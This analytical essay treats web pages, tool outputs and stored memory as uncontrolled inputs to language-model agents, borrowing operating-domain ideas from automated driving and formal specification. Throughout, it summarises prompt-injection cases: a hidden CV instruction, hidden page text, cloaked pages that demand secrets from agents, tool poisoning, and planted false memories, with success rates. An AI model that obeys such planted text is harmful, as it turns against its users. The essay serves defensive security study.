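# Retrieved documents and tool outputs as uncontrolled inputs to language-model agents

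## Agents, their context and the idea of an operating domain

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in a loop. At each pass the model reads some text and chooses a tool call, which is a request to search the web, open a file, execute a command or query another company's computer. The program carries out the call, and the model reads the result and chooses again. People use agents to fix software, research questions and buy things.

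Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from web pages, documents, search results and outside services rather than from its developer or user. This material may be careless, out of date or hostile. Makers of automated vehicles also do not control the surroundings in which their vehicles operate. They deal with this partly by stating the conditions under which a vehicle should work and claiming safety only for those conditions. It is unsettled whether anyone can write a comparable statement for an agent that reads the open web.

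### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is an engineer's account of how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works. The program first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer it runs on and the user's message. It then converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens from these, and the program turns them back into text.

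The model's output is either a message to the user or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call. A single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

The prompt mostly grows. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that this saves computation, because the computer that runs the model can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged part. As a side effect, a web page that the model opened at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, when the model may be deciding about something else. Long tasks are an exception, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter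 list of items that stands in for it.

All the text that the model reads before it produces its next output is usually called the context. It includes developer instructions, the user's request and tool results, which reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels guide the model in handling these parts but do not isolate them from one another. In Codex, each item in the opening prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and each tool result has the number of the call that produced it.

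*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a language model does not separate instructions from data the way a database can. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it in December 2025 for security staff who assumed that they had seen the problem before. If a web form inserts a visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the database language, the visitor can add commands of their own. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database engine cannot treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, or they can mark the data as data, but David C argues that both methods impose a distinction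 that the underlying technology does not contain.

The same thing shows up in a more formal description. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a control system. At step t the world is in some state Sₜ, and the agent receives a partial view of it:

Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)

Here Φ stands for whatever turns the world into something the model can read, such as a browser or a file reader. The agent then updates its memory:

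Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

The function μ combines the old memory, the new observation, the model's previous reasoning Zₜ₋₁ and the feedback Eₜ₋₁ from its last action. The model then samples new reasoning Zₜ given Mₜ and Oₜ, followed by an action Aₜ given Zₜ and Mₜ. The action changes the world, and the cycle repeats.

A web page is part of Sₜ, so it can enter Oₜ and from there affect the memory, the reasoning and the action. The equations have no separate symbol for the user's request, so it has to be part of the memory or the observation, along with everything else. This matches how the software works fairly well.

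Bad input to a chatbot without tools usually results in nothing worse than bad text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts a model that takes one input and returns one output with an agent that keeps information between sessions and can use a browser, a file system and a payment service. Chu holds that filters on input and output cover the first case. That probably overstates how well filters work, but the consequences do differ, because a sentence on a web page can lead the agent to make a payment.

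### Indirect prompt injection

Third-party content is text or data that neither the developer nor the user wrote and that enters the agent's context through retrieval or a tool. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in this content to make the agent act on the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. The attacker does not need access to the agent or the user's account, only the ability to write somewhere the agent is likely to read.

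The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, a stranger can reach it by planting text where a search will find it. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on their own test applications and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. In one case, the assistant ran in a browser sidebar and could read the page the user had open, and text on that page that was invisible to human visitors was enough to steer it.

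An attacker can be someone as ordinary as a job applicant. In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The software passes the CV to the model as data, but the model treats the hidden line as an instruction.

The systems that Greshake and colleagues attacked are long out of date, but the weakness remains. David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never remove it in the way they can remove SQL injection. He bases this judgement on how the models work and does not estimate how often attacks succeed against a given product. Third-party content can also cause problems without an attack. It can mislead an agent simply by being wrong, and Greshake and colleagues noted that retrieved text had already set off hostile replies from a chatbot by accident.

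### The operating domain of a vehicle

Manufacturers promise that an automated car will drive safely only under certain conditions, because none can promise this for every road in every storm. The standard term for these conditions is "operational design domain".

The definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014 and revised in April 2021. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, reproduces the wording of the 2018 edition. The domain is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence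 of certain traffic or road characteristics.

The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a standards organisation in the vehicle industry, includes the example of a motorway chauffeur, a system that drives a car on motorways. Its domain might be limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. When rain starts, the car is outside that domain, even though nothing in the car has broken.

What happens when a car leaves its operating domain depends on the level of automation, which J3016 grades from 0 (none) to 5 (full). iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a distributor's copy of the edition that SAE shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that does all the driving in dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway. When the jam clears, the car has left the domain and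 a human must drive. The feature signals the person to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself because it cannot rely on a person to take over.

Guidance from the University of York on the safety of autonomous systems requires the developer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a driver or by stopping. If the developer cannot show enough safety within the conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further. The developer therefore partly chooses the domain, and can accept a less useful system in order to make a safety claim that the evidence supports.

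Such a written statement, called a domain specification, has two main uses. First, testers learn from it what to cover. ASAM notes that the situations a vehicle may meet depend on its domain. Testers of a slow shuttle on fixed city routes need to include pedestrians and cyclists in their trials, while testers of the motorway chauffeur can spend their time on other things. Second, users learn when the safety claims stop applying. For example, if users know that the chauffeur's claims cover only dry roads, they know that the claims lapse when it starts to rain. AVSC, an industry consortium, wrote *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* so that manufacturers could explain their domains to public agencies and the general public in common terms.

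Regulators also use the concept. A document from the French transport ministry, DGITM (2022), cites the legal definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which the domain covers conditions such as speed range, weather, traffic and infrastructure, within boundaries set by the regulation. Operational design domains also appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which accompanies new United Nations rules on automated driving. UN News (2026) reported that those rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Not all of the rules are law yet. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the draft UN Regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

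A developer can also claim an unlimited operating domain. Under the ISO specification for describing these domains, iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a Level 5 system has an unlimited domain, meaning it can operate everywhere. This claim is the most demanding on the scale. If a developer releases a web-reading agent without stating its domain, users have to guess whether the developer is claiming an unlimited domain or making no claim.

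### A purchasing agent

For agents, the corresponding term is the operating domain, meaning the conditions under which the system should work and for which its developer makes safety claims. For example, an agent might buy spare parts for a small company. In a request of 25 tokens, its user asks it to find the cheapest replacement filter from approved suppliers and order it for at most 500 euros.

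The agent searches the web and gets back ten snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. Based on these, the model opens three web pages and a PDF with technical data. It then queries two suppliers through their APIs, the interfaces by which one program requests data such as price and stock from another. The total amount of reading, using illustrative lengths for each kind of item, is as follows.

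| What the agent reads | Items | Tokens each | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Web pages | 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| PDF | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| API responses | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 16 | | 19,000 |

There are 760 tokens of third-party content for every token of the request, nearly all of them from the pages and the PDF. If the program keeps its whole history, as Codex does on short tasks, all 19,000 tokens are in the context when the model writes the order. The user has probably seen none of this material. The developer could not have listed it in advance, because the model chose the pages during the task from snippets that did not exist in that form until the search ran.

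The limits on user requests are not hard to specify. They might allow only purchases of spare parts from a fixed list of suppliers, with one order per request and no order above 500 euros. The developer can have the program reject requests outside these limits, much as a driving feature designed for motorways can be blocked from engaging on a country lane.

Even when the request is well inside the limits, one of the three pages may show last year's price, the PDF may have a mistake in its table of compatible machines, or a seller may have added text to a product page to make agents favour it. Any of these could change which filter the agent orders and from whom, although the request would be the same 25 tokens. The developer can restrict the request, but can a specification place any binding condition on the other 19,000 tokens?

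## How third-party content becomes part of an agent's input

Before placing conditions on those 19,000 tokens, a developer has to know what they could contain. A log records what the agent read on one occasion, but a safety claim has to cover everything the agent could have read. This set of possible inputs has an exact definition.

### The effective input domain

Let s stand for the developer's instructions and u for the user's request. The agent starts with the context

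c₀ = s ⊕ u

where ⊕ means that the second text follows the first. The rest of the loop is a slightly simplified version of the one that Wen, Xiao and colleagues set out in *AgentSys* (2026). At step k, the agent's policy π, meaning the model together with the program around it, reads the context and picks an action aₖ. Everything outside the agent that can answer a tool call is its environment, which returns an observation oₖ. The program appends both:

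cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ aₖ ⊕ oₖ

An environment behaviour e is a rule that gives the next observation for every sequence of actions the agent might take. One such rule describes the web as it stood last Tuesday. Another describes the same web with one sentence changed on one page. Let U be the set of requests that the developer allows and E the set of environment behaviours that the specification allows. The effective input domain is

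D(U, E) = { c : some u in U and some e in E can lead the agent to the context c }

"Can lead" means "leads with a probability above zero", because the model samples its output and may act differently in two runs that start the same way. If the program shortens a long history, as Codex does, the appending rule changes but the definition still applies.

Restricting u does not bound this set if a tool can return arbitrary text. To see why, suppose the developer allows only one request, u*, and the agent may respond to it with a tool call a that can return any text at all. In other words, for every text x, the set E contains a behaviour that answers a with x. Under that behaviour, the agent can reach the context

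s ⊕ u* ⊕ a ⊕ x

The first three parts are the same, so two different texts x give two different contexts. D therefore has at least as many members as there are texts the tool can return, even though U has only one member. If the open-ended call comes later in the task, the same argument works with a longer shared beginning.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁵ possible sequences of 25 tokens, the length of the request for the filter, and 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 4,000 tokens, the assumed length of one web page. Most of the longer sequences are gibberish, but the developer cannot rule out any of them by limiting what the user may ask.

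The result depends on the agent being able to make the call. Limiting requests bounds the set if the limit excludes every request that could lead to an open-ended tool, but a purchasing agent could not then search for filters. The result also covers only what the agent might read, not what it does afterward. An agent might read any of those pages and still order the right part, and only tests or a proof about the agent can show whether it does. To bound D itself, a specification has to limit either E or the tools, and the developer controls only the tools.

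### What a typed interface changes

A typed interface limits a tool's answers to certain kinds of value. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions. The quarantined model can pass the privileged model integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers or choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance, but not free text.

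In their shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A review of any length therefore becomes one of 121 possible pairs. The agent that buys filters could similarly receive, for each supplier, a price in whole cents up to 500 euros, whether the part is in stock, and whether it fits (yes, no or unknown). That makes 50,001 × 2 × 3 = 300,006 possible observations, which a developer can write down and reason about.

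This bounds what the privileged model reads, but the quarantined model's input is as open as before. An attacker who takes control of the quarantined model can still pick any of the permitted values, such as a price of 12 euros for a 120-euro filter. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false or misleading inputs from the attacks they consider. In their shopping agent, the privileged model also still reads the rest of the product page as text, because the design treats only the reviews as untrusted. On a marketplace where sellers write their own product descriptions, a seller could put anything in that text. A typed interface therefore bounds D only if it covers every route by which text can arrive.

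### The channels

Third-party content can reach an agent's input by at least ten routes, which differ in who writes the content, who selects it for the task, and when its wording becomes final.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who selects it | When the wording becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Page authors; the search engine shortens their text | The search engine, given the agent's query | When the search runs |
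| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post or advertise there | The agent | When a fetcher downloads the page, perhaps for an earlier user |
| Uploaded files | The user, or whoever sent the user the file | The user | At upload |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The sender, then the agent's search of the mailbox | On sending |
| API responses | The service's operator and the people whose data it holds | The agent, through the details of its call | When the service answers |
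| Error messages | The remote server or the tool's own code | Nobody; a failure triggers them | When the call fails |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's author | Whoever connects the tool | When the agent loads them; the author may change them later |
| Installed skills | The skill's author | Whoever installs the skill | At installation or update |
| Stored memory | The agent, from what it read earlier | The memory system | When the agent saves the entry |
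| Messages from other agents | Another model, from its own context | The agent or program that shares out the work | On sending |

A chatbot's search results depend on a company that the user may never have heard of. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes a way to identify that company by putting marker strings on test websites. A marker that later appeared in a chatbot's answer showed which crawler had collected the page. This method traced Claude's answers to the crawler of the search engine Brave, and Copilot's to Bing's.

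An agent usually reads a web page through a fetcher, a program that downloads the page and converts it into text. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own websites and asked commercial AI services about them between September and November 2026. OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but rejected them. xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a long page. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a copy fetched for another, so the page text an agent receives can date from before its user asked anything.

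Uploaded files look like the user's own input, but someone else may have written them, like the applicants' CVs that a recruiter uploads in David C's example. An outsider who sends an email can also choose when the content arrives, and doesn't need a search engine to rank it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of an email that contains a request to forward files. The danger depends partly on what else is in the context, which may include sensitive information from earlier steps.

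A product description field in an API response can hold any text the seller likes, even though named fields make API responses look safer than web pages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, study a provider who controls only the material about its own product and knows nothing about the user. The agent reads this material alongside the user's preferences and history, so the provider can write general directions and leave the agent to fill in the personal reasons for buying.

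Error messages also affect what an agent does next, and some services store them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's service kept reporting a page as broken for up to about 11 hours after its owner had repaired it. OpenAI's service fetched the repaired page again after about 25 minutes, but its answer still quoted the old error in 70% of those trials.

Tool descriptions tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A description can contain instructions meant to misdirect the agent, which security researchers call tool poisoning. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers for this protocol that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Installed skills, which are packages of instructions and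 sometimes code for one type of work, are a harder case in one respect, because the agent is supposed to follow them. A rule against obeying third-party instructions would defeat their purpose.

Memory and messages between agents make it hard to see who wrote what. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, say that a record of an agent's run should include both. If one agent summarizes a seller's page for another, the summary arrives as a message from the first agent and may not name the seller.

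### Text that people do not see

A text extractor reads a web page's HTML, the code that describes the page, and generally ignores the styling rules that make some of it invisible to a person using a browser. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this by hiding six instructions in a fake council page about bin collections, using different methods. His extractor dropped the two in a code comment and an image's alternative text. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, including white text on a white background and a block styled not to display in browsers.

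The page listed the subscription price as £52, and one of the hidden passages contained an instruction to tell the user it was free. All three routes Saxton tried gave the right price and reported the four passages as untrusted. The test covered one page on one person's system, so it is weak evidence about how models respond, but it is better evidence about what reaches them, because that follows from how extractors work.

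An agent can also miss text that a human visitor would see. Chen and colleagues found that none of the three API services they tested for this could read text that a page adds by running a script. Agents that work from screenshots miss blocks that the browser does not draw, but they can read words inside a picture. An inspector who approves a page after looking at it in a browser may therefore be approving text that the agent never receives.

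### Different pages for agents and people

A website can also show agents a different page from the one it shows people. Serving different content to different kinds of visitor is called cloaking, and spammers have long used it to show search engines a more respectable page than the one people get. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built an internal site that showed people documentation for a programming interface but showed agents a page demanding a secret value from the user's computer as proof of identity. The attack succeeded with all three models he tried in the programming tool Cursor (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). He does not say how many runs he made, and newer models have replaced these three, but the experiment does show that the trick is easy to set up.

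It requires the site to recognise an agent. Some agents are easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identify themselves by name when they request a page. xAI's fetchers present themselves as ordinary browsers and connect from more than a thousand networks. Agents that operate a full browser are also harder to identify by name, but they behave differently from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven such agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and using a forum on a test site. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the screen. A classifier trained on such signs detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, which many websites use for protection, detected one.

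*FP-Agent* was meant to help site owners manage traffic, but the same signals would also let a site decide which page to send, at least until later agents imitate people better, as they may well do. The environment behaviour e then depends on who is asking and on the request, so an inspector has to visit as the agent to see what the agent would get.

### The gap between checking and acting

Pages also change while the agent is thinking. Programmers call the resulting flaw "time of check to time of use": a program checks that something is true, and by the time it acts on this, it no longer is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for agents that operate a browser. Let w₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks at it and w₂ its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, w) is the actual button or value that action a refers to in state w. The flaw occurs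 when

Bind(a, w₁) ≠ Bind(a, w₂)

On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the spot where the agent was about to click. In another case, the user asks for a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but while the model is still working, the price rises to $700 and the button stays in the same place. All ten open-source agents tested failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked on a named element of the page often avoided the misplaced click, while agents that clicked on a screen position did not. Selecting a named element didn't protect against the price change, because the agent was still clicking the correct button.

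The researchers' remedy is to check for changes just before each action, which shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. This check cannot close the gap completely because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page.

The same gap exists between any two tool calls. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and judged that 56 had a step that relied on information read earlier staying the same. They labelled the tasks by hand according to what could go wrong, so the count measures how many tasks are exposed, not how often harm results.

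When an agent reads stored copies, the text may already be out of date when it reaches the model. Chen and colleagues asked four services for public figures that change every few minutes or faster. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. An agent could therefore conclude that a price is below its limit from a figure that is half a day old, when the current price is above it. This would still satisfy a specification that covers only the context, since the text was accurate when it was fetched.

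### Content that outlasts the task

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which the agent saves in a store and searches in later sessions. The search does not verify where an entry came from. With long-term memory, a task no longer starts from s ⊕ u. It starts from

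c₀ = s ⊕ m ⊕ u

where m is whatever the memory system has found relevant. Since m can contain text from any page that the agent read in the past, a task can start with third-party content even if it uses no tools at all. This closes the escape from the earlier result, unless the developer also limits what the agent may save or retrieve.

Suppose that in March a seller's page leads the purchasing agent to note that the company prefers this seller's brand. In June the user asks for a different part. The agent then reads the note alongside the request, and the note looks like something the user once said. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports tests of this kind of attack, in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a false fact about its user. The assistant stored the false fact in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5. When it later retrieved the fact, it took the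 attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model. That range excludes cases in which the assistant never retrieved the fact, so the overall rate must be lower.

How much stored content returns in later sessions depends on the memory system as well as the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 multi-session tasks. All five let planted content through, but its later effects varied considerably between systems.

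### How one page changes which pages follow

The agent writes each query after reading earlier results, so what it reads early affects what it retrieves later. Suppose the first page the purchasing agent opens states that the manufacturer has replaced the filter with the F-20. The agent then searches for the F-20 and gets back ten snippets about that model, perhaps none of them from a page that a search for the old number would have found. If the statement is false, the agent may spend the rest of the task reading accurate pages about the wrong filter, even though nobody instructed it to.

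If the agent chooses its next page from the links on the current one, the author of the current page determines its options, as the search engine did one step earlier. With ten links per page and three clicks, there are 1,000 possible paths, and a different starting page could lead to 1,000 others that share no pages with these.

There is some evidence that early content has more influence on an agent. Wen and colleagues grouped attacks on an undefended agent by the round in which the planted text first appeared. In four-round tasks, the attack succeeded in 60.5% of cases when the text appeared in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and none in the fourth. In three-round tasks, the rates for the first and second rounds were close, at 40.3% and 35.0%. Wen and colleagues attribute the four-round pattern to the text staying in the context for every later decision, but an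 early page can also redirect later queries, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. The tasks in each group may also have differed.

The feedback also makes the effective input domain depend on the particular agent. The policy π helps determine which contexts are reachable, so replacing the model changes D even if the web stays the same. The new model may phrase its queries differently and open pages that the old one never found, and logs from the old agent will not include those pages.

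## Whether a domain can include conditions that nobody controls

The effective input domain depends on what the outside world may send, and the developer controls only the tools. It is a short step from there to a general argument against specifications for any agent that reads the web:

1. A domain specification must bound the inputs for which the developer claims safety.
2. Neither the developer nor the user chooses the wording of third-party content.
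3. Nobody can bound an input that they do not choose.
4. So no domain specification can cover third-party content.

A specification almost certainly has to bound the inputs, since one that excludes nothing amounts to the Level 5 claim of an unlimited domain. Outsiders do choose the wording of what the agent reads, although a developer can decide which sites it may open. The mistake is in premise 3. Carmakers choose neither the weather nor the other people on the road, yet *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that a vehicle's domain normally covers both. The maker of the motorway chauffeur can limit its safety claim to dry roads even though it cannot keep a road dry.

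A developer can therefore make a claim depend on a condition they cannot bring about. The value of such a claim depends on what happens when the condition fails.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists split a conditional claim into two parts. The assumption is what must hold of a system's surroundings, and the guarantee is what the system then promises. Under the approach of Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, a component has to behave correctly only when its environment does. Lamport gives the general form as

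E ⇒ M

where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. This E does the same job as the set of allowed environment behaviours in the definition of D(U, E).

The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, so the whole statement is true whenever E is false, whatever the system does. Suppose a developer promises that if every page is accurate and honest, the agent will order the cheapest suitable filter. If a seller lies and the agent orders a filter that does not fit, the developer has still kept the promise.

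An assumption protects users only if somebody enforces it. Sometimes a person or institution can make the surroundings comply. Otherwise, the system can check the assumption and stop when the assumption no longer holds. For example, the chauffeur can enforce "this feature drives only in dry weather" by measuring the rain and handing over control, even though it cannot control the weather. If nobody does either, the assumption changes who is blamed for an accident but does not help prevent one.

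Promises of this kind can also be circular. Abadi and Lamport point out that each component is part of the others' environments. Two developers whose agents exchange summaries might each promise accurate summaries on the condition that the incoming ones are accurate. Both agents could then send false summaries without either developer breaking a promise. The paper gives a proof rule for combining components, but a developer would first need a precise specification of each agent to use it.

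The software engineer Michael Jackson built his account of requirements on the same separation, which gave his 1995 keynote lecture its title, "The World and the Machine". Wayne, in a post also called *The World and the Machine*, puts it simply: the machine is the part of a system that you directly control, and the world is all the rest. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the customer's wish about the world R, the specification of the machine S, and the known facts about the world E. The developer has to show that

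E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor turns on when the car is 8.25 inches below a floor, the software switches off the motor, and the car rises another 8 inches before it halts. It stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If a worn brake lets the car rise 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor. The software still does what S requires, but E is no longer true.

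Jackson also warned that a new system can change its own environment, and that E has to describe the world as it will be after the change. He cited traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. Web pages are hard to predict too. Once sellers know that agents do the shopping, they have a reason to write product pages for agents, and a description of last year's pages may no longer be accurate.

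### Inputs that a system cannot refuse

In the 1980s, researchers studying factories, networks and other systems that react to outside events worked out much of what a designer can guarantee when the environment supplies the inputs.

In *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, Lynch and Tuttle (1988) model each component as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states. The automaton controls when it performs its outputs, but it must have a next step for every input in every state. One of their examples is a candy machine with two buttons. If a customer presses the first button and then the second before any candy drops, the machine cannot ignore the second press, and the customer gets a different bar.

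Lynch and Tuttle give designers two ways to handle bad inputs. A designer can let the automaton do anything afterwards, which leads back to a promise of the form E ⇒ M, or require it to detect the bad input and respond with an error message. The program around a language model can discard a tool result before the model reads it, but then the program's filter has to accept every possible text, and its value depends on what it can detect.

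Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, worked out exactly which behaviours a controller can enforce. Their systems move from event to event, such as a machine starting a job or breaking down. A supervisor, the controlling program, can disable some events but not others, and a breakdown is one that it cannot disable. Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically occur, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and K the set of sequences that the designer wants to permit, including the beginnings of each one. K is controllable if

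KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event could follow a permitted sequence, the sequence with that event added must also be permitted. Ramadge and Wonham show that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly K, the set of permitted sequences, if and only if K meets this condition. If K does not, it still has a largest controllable part, but that part may be empty.

A small version of the theory, applied to the purchasing agent, needs four events. The agent can *open* a page and place an *order*, and the supervisor can disable both. Between *open* and *order*, the page arrives with a *true* or a *false* price, which the seller decides. Suppose K permits only runs in which no false price arrives. After *open*, *false* can occur and take the run outside K, so K is not controllable. Its largest controllable part contains only the run in which the agent never opens a page. If K instead allows false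 prices to arrive but forbids an order after one, it is controllable, because the supervisor can disable *order*.

However, this solution requires the supervisor to detect which event occurred. A program receives the same text, "12 euros", whether the price is true or false. Without other information, it has to block either all such orders or none. Ramadge and Wonham treat incomplete observation as a separate problem, and it is probably the larger one for web text.

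There are specifications that no system can guarantee. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper (1989), in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, describe a specification as the rules of a game between the system and its environment. The system wins if the resulting behaviour satisfies the specification, and the specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that always wins. For example, "The agent never places an order above 500 euros" is realizable because only the agent places orders, but "The company always receives the right filter" is unrealizable because a seller can ship the wrong one whatever the agent does.

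Abadi and colleagues prove that, for nearly all specifications that anyone would write in practice, an unrealizable one fails in at least one environment even when the designer knows that environment completely. An example is a seller who always ships the wrong part. Satisfying the specification in one particular known environment is much easier, because that environment only has to permit a single acceptable run.

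*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows how to work within these limits, using the example of a turnstile at a zoo. Visitors control the coins and the pushes on the barrier, and the software controls only the lock. The zoo wants to ensure that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot make anyone insert a coin, but it can prevent entries by locking the barrier, which visitors have to push to get in. The finished specification therefore constrains only the lock.

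The developer of the purchasing agent can also make the program that submits payments reject any order above 500 euros, whatever the pages contain, but this will not stop the agent from paying 120 euros for the wrong filter.

### Four tests for a domain condition

Control was the wrong thing to ask for. A condition that nobody controls can still be part of a usable domain if four things are true of it:

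- The developer can define it.
- The system can recognise at run time whether it holds.
- Evidence covers how the system behaves while it holds.
- The system has a safe response for when it stops holding.

These are roughly the York guidance's requirements for vehicle developers, with the need for a definition made explicit. If the developer cannot define the condition, testers do not know what to test. If the system cannot recognise it, nobody enforces the assumption. There is no reason to believe the guarantee without evidence, and detecting that the system has left its domain does not make it safer unless it also has a safe response.

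| Test | Rain | Other drivers | Text from the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Millimetres per hour | Types of road user, speeds, density of traffic | Easy by website or file format; hard by whether the text is harmless to the agent |
| Recognition | A rain sensor | Cameras and radar, though intentions stay hidden | Something has to read the text, and a false price can look like a true one |
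| Evidence | Trials in rain, which changes little from year to year | Trials in traffic, where habits change slowly | Trials on the texts and attacks that testers thought of |
| Safe response | Slow down, hand over or stop | Brake or stop | Stop and ask the user, if something detects the problem |

Rain passes all four tests fairly well. Other drivers do less well, but a developer can still describe and test most of their behavior. Open web text does worst, for two reasons.

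One reason is that text affects an agent through its meaning. Rain affects a car through friction and visibility, which engineers can measure, and slightly heavier rain usually has a slightly larger effect. A tiny change to text can have a large effect. For example, adding the word "not" to a note about which filter fits can reverse the note's meaning, even though the rest of the page is unchanged. A tester who tries two similar pages therefore cannot assume that the agent will handle all the pages in between similarly.

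The people who write web text can also adapt to the agent. A seller who learns that an agent ignores one kind of claim can try another, whereas rain does not change when a manufacturer publishes a car's wet-weather limits. Drivers adapt too, and might start cutting in front of an automated car if they learn that it always gives way. But they do this to one car at a time and at some risk to themselves, while a single web page can affect every agent that opens it, and its author can rewrite it with almost no effort.

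A purchasing agent can usually stop and wait a day for its user to answer without hurting anyone, whereas a car cannot safely stop in the middle of a motorway. But if the model decides when to stop, the text that should make it stop is already in its context and may influence the decision. A separate program can avoid this problem for conditions that it can check by itself, such as the price or the supplier's name. Stopping also doesn't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

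This gives a better argument than the one at the start. A safety claim that depends on a condition is usable only if the condition passes the four tests. "The content is harmless" does not pass them for an agent on the open web, so a specification that relies on it does not support a safety claim. This conclusion depends on what developers can currently define, detect and test, so better methods could change it. It also does not rule out conditions on where content comes from, what form it takes or what the agent may do after reading it.

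### Evidence for a whole domain

Aviation has some of the strictest rules on how evidence must cover a domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of AI components to show that their test data cover the entire operational design domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) splits this requirement into completeness, meaning that the data span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representativeness, meaning that they follow the distribution specified for the domain.

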